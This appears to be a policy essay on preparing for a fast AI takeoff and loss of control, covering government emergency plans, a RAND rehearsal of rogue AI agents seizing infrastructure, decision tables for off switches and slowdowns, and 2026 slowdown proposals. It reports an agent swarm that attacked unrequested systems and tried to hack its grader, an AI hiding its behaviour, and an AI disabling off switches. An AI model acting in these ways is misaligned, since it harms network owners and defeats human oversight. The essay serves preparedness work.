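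Somani and colleagues find no clear threshold at which loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The United States has a scale for cyberattacks that runs from level zero ("white") to level five ("black"), which means an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the government's stability or American lives. Matthews reports in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* that the plan using this scale dates from 2016 and that the government released a draft update in December 2024. The draft (CISA, 2025) makes a Cyber Response Group responsible for policy and a separate group responsible for day-to-day coordination. This system would fit a rogue AI that broke into power stations fairly well, but an AI that gained influence by earning money and making allies might never reach level one.

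In Britain, the department responsible for a subject normally leads the response to a crisis in it, and a central directorate formed in 2025 coordinates the most serious cases (Cabinet Office, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan*, 2026). How this would work for AI is less clear. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked what coordinated the government's preparations for loss of control of AI. The minister for AI replied in writing, describing research but naming no coordinating body (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A colleague answered a related question by saying that the 2025 National Risk Register treated AI as a chronic risk (Jarvis, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government uses that label for threats that build up over the medium to long term, so it suits the last two rows of the table of speeds much better than the first two.

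By October the government had changed its tone. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announces work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, and warns that a major one "could play out quicker and wider" than the incidents governments are designed to handle. Ministers were still considering how companies should report near misses.

China's emergency law divides emergency response into four phases, which are prevention, early warning, rescue and recovery. The country's cybersecurity standards committee has adopted the same phases for AI, but *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) argues that the mechanisms for preparedness are underdeveloped.

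Even modest plans have taken years to develop. In July 2024, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) urged the American government to prepare for AI emergencies, including loss of control. A year later, the government's AI Action Plan called for a federal capacity to respond to AI incidents. In May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026) were still "sketching the problem space" in their slides, *AI Incident Management*. The voluntary practices came in October, 27 months after Wasil and colleagues' proposal. Governments would move faster in a crisis, but they would be using whatever they had built by then.

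### What a rehearsal found

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises in which the research organisation RAND rehearsed a loss of control over AI. The exercises began in spring 2025, and the 50 participants included seven current or former senior officials. They played the American president's top security advisers during a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

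In the first half, the players' advice depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to deter it from moving against Taiwan, but if a rogue AI had, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They thought it would be very hard to do both. In the exercise, they learned who was responsible after a week. How much such a delay matters depends on the speed of growth. In a week, a sector that doubles every 16 days grows by 35 percent, and one that doubles every two days grows elevenfold.

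Some measures made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and protecting military communications. But the players doubted that the government could shut down particular robots or infrastructure quickly. It didn't know which systems were most at risk, and it would need help from the companies that make and run them, many of which are abroad. Some players suggested building physical off switches into the machines, while others worried about security and civil rights.

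In the second half they looked for ways to strike back, from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They also wanted a back channel to China set up in advance and backups for food, finance and health care. One group realised that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone network they needed to coordinate all this.

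Two groups discussed what to tell the public and couldn't agree on whether to encourage people to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Curi (2026) reported in October that AI companies were privately preparing for a public backlash after an AI catastrophe (*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*).

Many players thought an effective response to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible. That is weak evidence about a real case, because in the scenario the agents had already spread worldwide before the players learned what they were. The exercises are better evidence of gaps in preparation. People with government experience asked for a plan, a list of vulnerable systems and a way to switch them off, and said the country had none of these ready.

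### Whether anyone will sound the alarm

All these plans assume that someone will recognise the emergency. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that there will never be an agreed signal that AGI is close and that it is time to act. He cited a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported it. In groups of three, someone reported it in only 38 percent of cases, although at least one of three people acting independently would have done so 98 percent of the time. Each student saw the others sitting calmly and concluded that nothing was wrong.

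Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm helps mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected no equivalent for AI. Even the people building a technology can misjudge how close it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the two flew in 1903.

People who expect gradual change, such as Christiano, can reply that if weaker systems transform parts of the economy before stronger ones arrive, the world will get many warnings, and people who ignore the first can act on the third or fourth. How much the later warnings help depends on the doubling time. Suppose everyone ignores an automated sector for five doublings after it reaches 1 percent. With yearly doublings, they have more than a year and a half left before parity. With 16-day doublings they have 26 days, and with two-day doublings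 just over three days.

The early months of COVID-19 show that repeated warnings don't guarantee a prompt response. Italy found its first local outbreak on 21 February 2020 and locked down the whole country 17 days later. Cases had been doubling roughly every three days. Britain saw this and still waited another two weeks to lock down. But both countries acted within five weeks of the Italian outbreak. That would be fast enough to respond to an industrial sector that doubled every year. It would also be fast enough for one that doubled every 16 days, if people noticed it at 1 percent.

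Governments could also agree in advance on what will count as an alarm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a scale for this. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 covers consistent patterns across different uses. Level 4 includes measurable harm or evidence that an AI is strategically hiding what it does. At Level 5, corrective measures no longer work. An emergency response would therefore have to begin by Level 4, but an AI that hid its behaviour well enough might show no sign of having reached that level.

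In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent part of life. People might then get used to them and take less notice of warnings, as hospital staff do when monitors beep all day. A fixed trigger would help because it works regardless of how many false alarms people have heard, as when an exchange automatically halts trading at a 7 percent fall.

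## Choosing preparations when the speed is unknown

An automated sector that doubles every year gives people more than six years to respond, and one that doubles every 16 days gives them 15 weeks. Governments and companies have to decide what to prepare while both remain credible. Suppose the fast case has probability p. If a measure costs c and is worth F in the fast case and S in the slow one, its expected net benefit is

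pF + (1 − p)S − c.

The table applies this to three measures. The values are invented, in billions of dollars of harm avoided.

| Measure | Cost | Worth if fast | Worth if slow | Net at p = 10% | Net at 30% | Net at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switches for data centres, with legal authority to use them | 20 | 100 | 10 | −1 | 17 | 44 |
| Better cyber defences for power, water and hospitals | 10 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
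| A ten-year retraining programme for displaced workers | 15 | 0 | 60 | 39 | 27 | 9 |

Building off switches in advance would help little if AI changed the world slowly, because people could still build them after the first signs appeared. If the change were fast, retraining workers would not help at all, because jobs would have changed again before the first course ended.

A planner who can afford only one measure should choose retraining if p, the probability of the fast case, is below 25 percent, cyber defences if it is between 25 and 44 percent, and off switches if it is higher. A planner who can afford all three should buy them all whenever p is between 11 and 75 percent. With that budget, two planners who put p at 20 and 70 percent would buy the same measures.

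The size of the possible loss can matter more than its probability. If the switches prevented a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, they would be worth buying if p were above 1 percent, and they would be the best single purchase if p were above about 5 percent.

### What can be left to later AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, describe several kinds of problem that people can't safely leave until later. Some people would work only on alignment in advance, because a misaligned superintelligence would take over and make other preparations irrelevant, while an aligned one could solve the remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems, where it may be better to wait for an AI that could do the same work better. Searching for drug candidates by hand today, for example, helps only until AI takes over the search. They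 also see limited value in preparing for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late, though they want a few people to develop expertise in it.

Some problems arise before the AI that could solve them exists. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. A more capable AI built later couldn't restore the balance of power if that group controlled it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a milder example, the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but the agents could attack networks before their makers could reliably control them.

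Other problems have to be solved early, while they still can be. For example, the United States and China could agree now that whichever of them reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They would have to agree before either side wins, because the winner would have no reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that both might sign, because a guaranteed 20 percent of future power is worth more to a country than a 20 percent chance of all of it.

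The window for agreeing to share power could close years before anyone builds a superintelligence, as soon as one side feels confident enough of winning. Suppose each country values a share of power at its square root, so that a fifth of the power is worth 0.45 and all of it is worth 1. Under a deal that gives the winner 80 percent and the loser 20, a country with even odds of winning expects a value of 0.67, compared with 0.5 without a deal. But a country that puts its chance of winning above 81 percent expects to do better by refusing. The deal also has to hold afterwards, when the winner may be strong enough to break it. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard, though they think AI might help.

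Precedents are another reason to start early. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant space agreement stayed in force almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, which shows that early rules can last, and bad ones might too. But nobody could profitably mine an asteroid during those years, so countries had little reason to break the rules on resources. A country that could double its industry with material from space would have a much stronger reason.

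Preparations with long lead times matter most in a fast takeoff. An American president serves for four years, so the chance that a scheduled presidential election falls within a given 15-week period is about 7 percent. Whoever was in office when a 15-week takeoff began would almost certainly make the decisions. A takeoff with yearly doublings would include at least one election. MacAskill and Moorhouse's advice to put responsible people in power beforehand is therefore much more urgent if p is high.

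Governments also need time to give officials access to AI. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, American and British civil servants working on sensitive subjects couldn't easily use the best models available to the public. Changing the purchasing rules and training staff would be useful however fast AI changes the world, and would let governments leave other problems to AI sooner.

### Preparing for the fastest credible case

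One strategy is to plan for the fastest case that the evidence allows. People who prepare for a fast change and get a slow one have wasted money, but if they make the opposite mistake, they may have no chance to correct it. The AI Futures Project similarly opposes governments giving some risks low priority by calling them speculative or not yet immediate.

This reasoning can justify almost anything if the imagined loss is large enough. One safeguard is to check whether the measure would work in the case used to justify it. An AI that could transform industry within months might also be able to disable off switches. If the switches had only a one in ten chance of working, the benefit of 1,000 in the earlier example would fall back to 100. Another safeguard is to treat a fast case as credible only if it includes a chain of steps with a plausible time for each.

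Some preparations can do harm if the fast case never comes. A government that gives itself the power to shut down any data centre might still have that power in thirty years and could use it against a newspaper or an opposition party.

### Building resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change the economy over decades, worry most about such harms. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from whatever goes wrong. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises their four kinds of measure:

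- protecting democratic institutions and civil society
- building the technical and political capabilities that defences will need
- taking steps that help however AI develops
- adopting policies that make sense only if AI stays under human control

They also want governments to fund research into risks and monitor what happens, treating better evidence as a goal in itself. They doubt that anyone can assign meaningful probabilities to an AI catastrophe, because there is nothing like the accident records insurers use to set prices.

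That is a fair criticism of any precise value for p, but a planner only needs to know whether p is above or below a threshold. Someone who decides not to buy the off switches in the table is also assuming that p is below 11 percent.

The main dispute is over restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Limiting advanced AI to a few licensed companies, for instance, would concentrate power and leave many defenders without good tools. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* calls for stronger justification for measures that cut off beneficial uses to stop a few criminals, or that rely on emergency declarations instead of ordinary lawmaking. The legal review site Jotwell points out that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose only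 what they see as overly aggressive safety laws, such as the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. Their argument is compatible with laws on deepfakes or lost jobs.

Resilience is the best default where it resembles the cyber defences in the table, which are useful at any speed. It is weaker where it relies on learning from small failures, because a sector that doubled every 16 days could reach parity before an inquiry into the first failure finished.

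The two strategies also conflict over how widely to use AI. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan advises policymakers to "improve resilience, promote diffusion". Wider use gives more hospitals and power companies AI tools for defence, but it also gives a misaligned AI more systems to act through. Which effect matters more depends on whether people can keep the AI under control, so better cyber defences alone won't settle the disagreement.

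### Buying time

A third strategy is to slow AI down. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra says she would gladly do so if it gave people a year or two to absorb technology from 2100 before they had to deal with technology from 2200. She argues that human judgement doesn't speed up with the machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if the events of the twentieth century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within a day would have been "filled with far more risks".

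Delaying an industrial explosion by a year gives people another year to prepare before it starts, but if the sector still doubles every 16 days, they have the same 15 weeks between the 1 percent sign and parity. Halving the growth rate extends that period to 30 weeks.

What people slow down also matters. Slower AI research means less thinking is available for everything else. Limits on robot production would directly lengthen the doubling time and be fairly easy to check, but they wouldn't stop an AI that acted through existing computers. Limits on deployment protect the public from today's models while companies keep building better ones, which could make an eventual release more abrupt.

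MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest three ways to make the fastest period more manageable. The leading country could build a lead and then use it to go slowly. Governments could adopt rules that are sensible anyway and also take time, such as compulsory testing before release. Or researchers could improve algorithms sooner, so that the intelligence explosion starts earlier but has less room to accelerate. This last idea is the opposite of a pause, and it uses up time people could have spent preparing.

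Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't act as agents or deceive anyone very well. Studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn from today's models both how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

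Slowing down also means that some people die who could have been saved. In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, an August 2025 interview, John Collison asked whether the big risk was really that people would slow AI down and miss out on the welfare it could bring. Amodei answered that members of his family had died of diseases that became curable a few years later.

About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a third of those deaths, and a one-year slowdown delayed this by a full year, 20 million more people would die, equal to 0.25 percent of the 8 billion people now alive. Counting only people now alive, the slowdown would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.25 percentage points. Many people who worry about extinction expect a larger reduction than that, while those who think the danger is negligible expect almost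 no reduction to offset the 20 million deaths. Companies could prevent some of these deaths by continuing to use existing models for medical research while they held back more capable ones.

Competition limits how long a slowdown can last. If a country leads by eight months and stops completely, its rival catches up in eight months. If it continues at half speed, the rival catches up in 16 months, by which time the leader has made eight months of progress instead of 16. Either way, the leader has delayed its own progress by eight months. Without an agreement, a leader that wants to stay ahead can't delay its progress by more than its lead unless it also slows the rival.

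*AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that competition is a reason not to slow down at all. It rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but accepts that their policies may be right, because it holds that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries get better at attacking. That is a good reason to keep working on defence, but a weaker one for speeding up research whose results its makers can't yet control, since a misaligned AI could harm the country that built it first.

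### The proposals of 2026

Amodei made his case for slowing down in September 2026. He was worried that AI's growing role in building its own successors had sped up progress drastically since the summer. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His plan doesn't halt training, but gives companies and outside evaluators time to check each advance. It has three steps:

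1. Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

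Others in the industry wanted something similar. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman supported a voluntary slowdown and that more than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the US government for regulation.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed turning these ideas into law, along with risk assessments, testing and audits, and a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself entirely without people. Amodei still rejected a pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe development was possible. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues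 for it.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks Amodei's plan would allow too little time. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing. Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long alignment will take. A domestic slowdown might fit within the American lead if alignment takes one or two years, but a ten-year slowdown would require an agreement with China.

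The early signs for such an agreement were mixed. Amodei had also urged Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports a hostile response from China's commerce ministry. In *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, the Chinese commentator Zhou (2026) argues that the debate was really about who gets to define safety and write the rules, not about pace. Anthropic has a commercial interest in those rules, but Amodei may still be right about the danger. By November he was praising the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

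The American government preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei says the accord also encourages companies to accept embedded evaluators. These evaluators would make later limits easier to check, but the accord itself doesn't slow anything down.

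Britain proposed international commitments on 30 November. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says Andy Burnham will seek a "Manchester Compact" while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would have four guardrails. First, AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Second, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Third, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage these risks. Fourth, the public should be able to trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

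Burnham was responding to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. According to Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham read part of the letter to a parliamentary committee, including the statement that it is "highly uncertain" how far AI will go in building better AI. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that the institute saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

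None of the four guardrails limits how fast companies may develop AI, but reporting and independent checks would help enforce a limit later. The government also promised cyber defences that would be useful however fast AI advances. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring data centres under tougher security rules and require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Parliament can pass that bill without waiting for other countries, whereas the compact needs agreement from governments including those of the United States and China. If a fast takeoff began in early 2027, Britain would probably face it without the compact.

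Anthropic has also argued, according to Scientific American, that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. Preparing such an option costs much less than using it. Suppose a slowdown costs 100 and is worth 300 in the fast case but nothing in the slow one. Starting it now pays off only if p is above a third. A government could instead spend 5 on inspectors, draft agreements and chip records, and slow development down only if signs of the fast case appeared. If there is an 80 percent chance that those signs appear in time, the option has a net value of

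0.8 × p × (300 − 100) − 5.

That is positive whenever p is above about 3 percent, and it beats slowing down immediately unless p is above 68 percent. If the signs have only a 20 percent chance of appearing in time, an immediate slowdown is better when p is above 37 percent, so people who favour waiting for evidence have to show that it would come early enough. The calculation ignores false alarms, which would make the option less valuable.

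### Revising the plan when an indicator moves

When an indicator moves, the new probability depends on how much more likely the reading is in the fast case than in the slow one. Suppose a planner starts with p at 20 percent, or odds of one to four. If the robot stock then grows fast, and such growth is four times as likely in the fast case, the odds become even and p rises to 50 percent. The best single purchase in the table then changes from retraining to off switches. A reading that is about equally likely in both cases should hardly change the plan.

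A few rules make such revisions easier to carry out:

- Start at once on anything that takes longer to prepare than the fast case would allow. No indicator can give enough notice for it.
- For everything else, write down the threshold, the action and the person who must act before the reading arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest one possible trigger, the point at which AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. Without a trigger, each advance may look too modest to justify a response.
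- Change only the part of the estimate that the indicator measures. A jump in hacking ability is a reason to bring forward cyber defences, but not limits on robot production.
- Act on the first reading if the measure is cheap and easy to undo, such as extra inspections. Ask for a second, independent reading before an expensive or lasting one, provided there is time to wait for it.
- Don't count the same evidence twice. If a new model raises benchmark scores and AI revenue together, the two readings shouldn't each multiply the odds by four.
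- Let the plan loosen as well as tighten. In June, Amodei wrote that AI might need more aggressive regulation if it became more of a threat, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Emergency powers should also expire on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew them, so that a government that prepared for a fast takeoff has to justify keeping them if change turns out to be slow.
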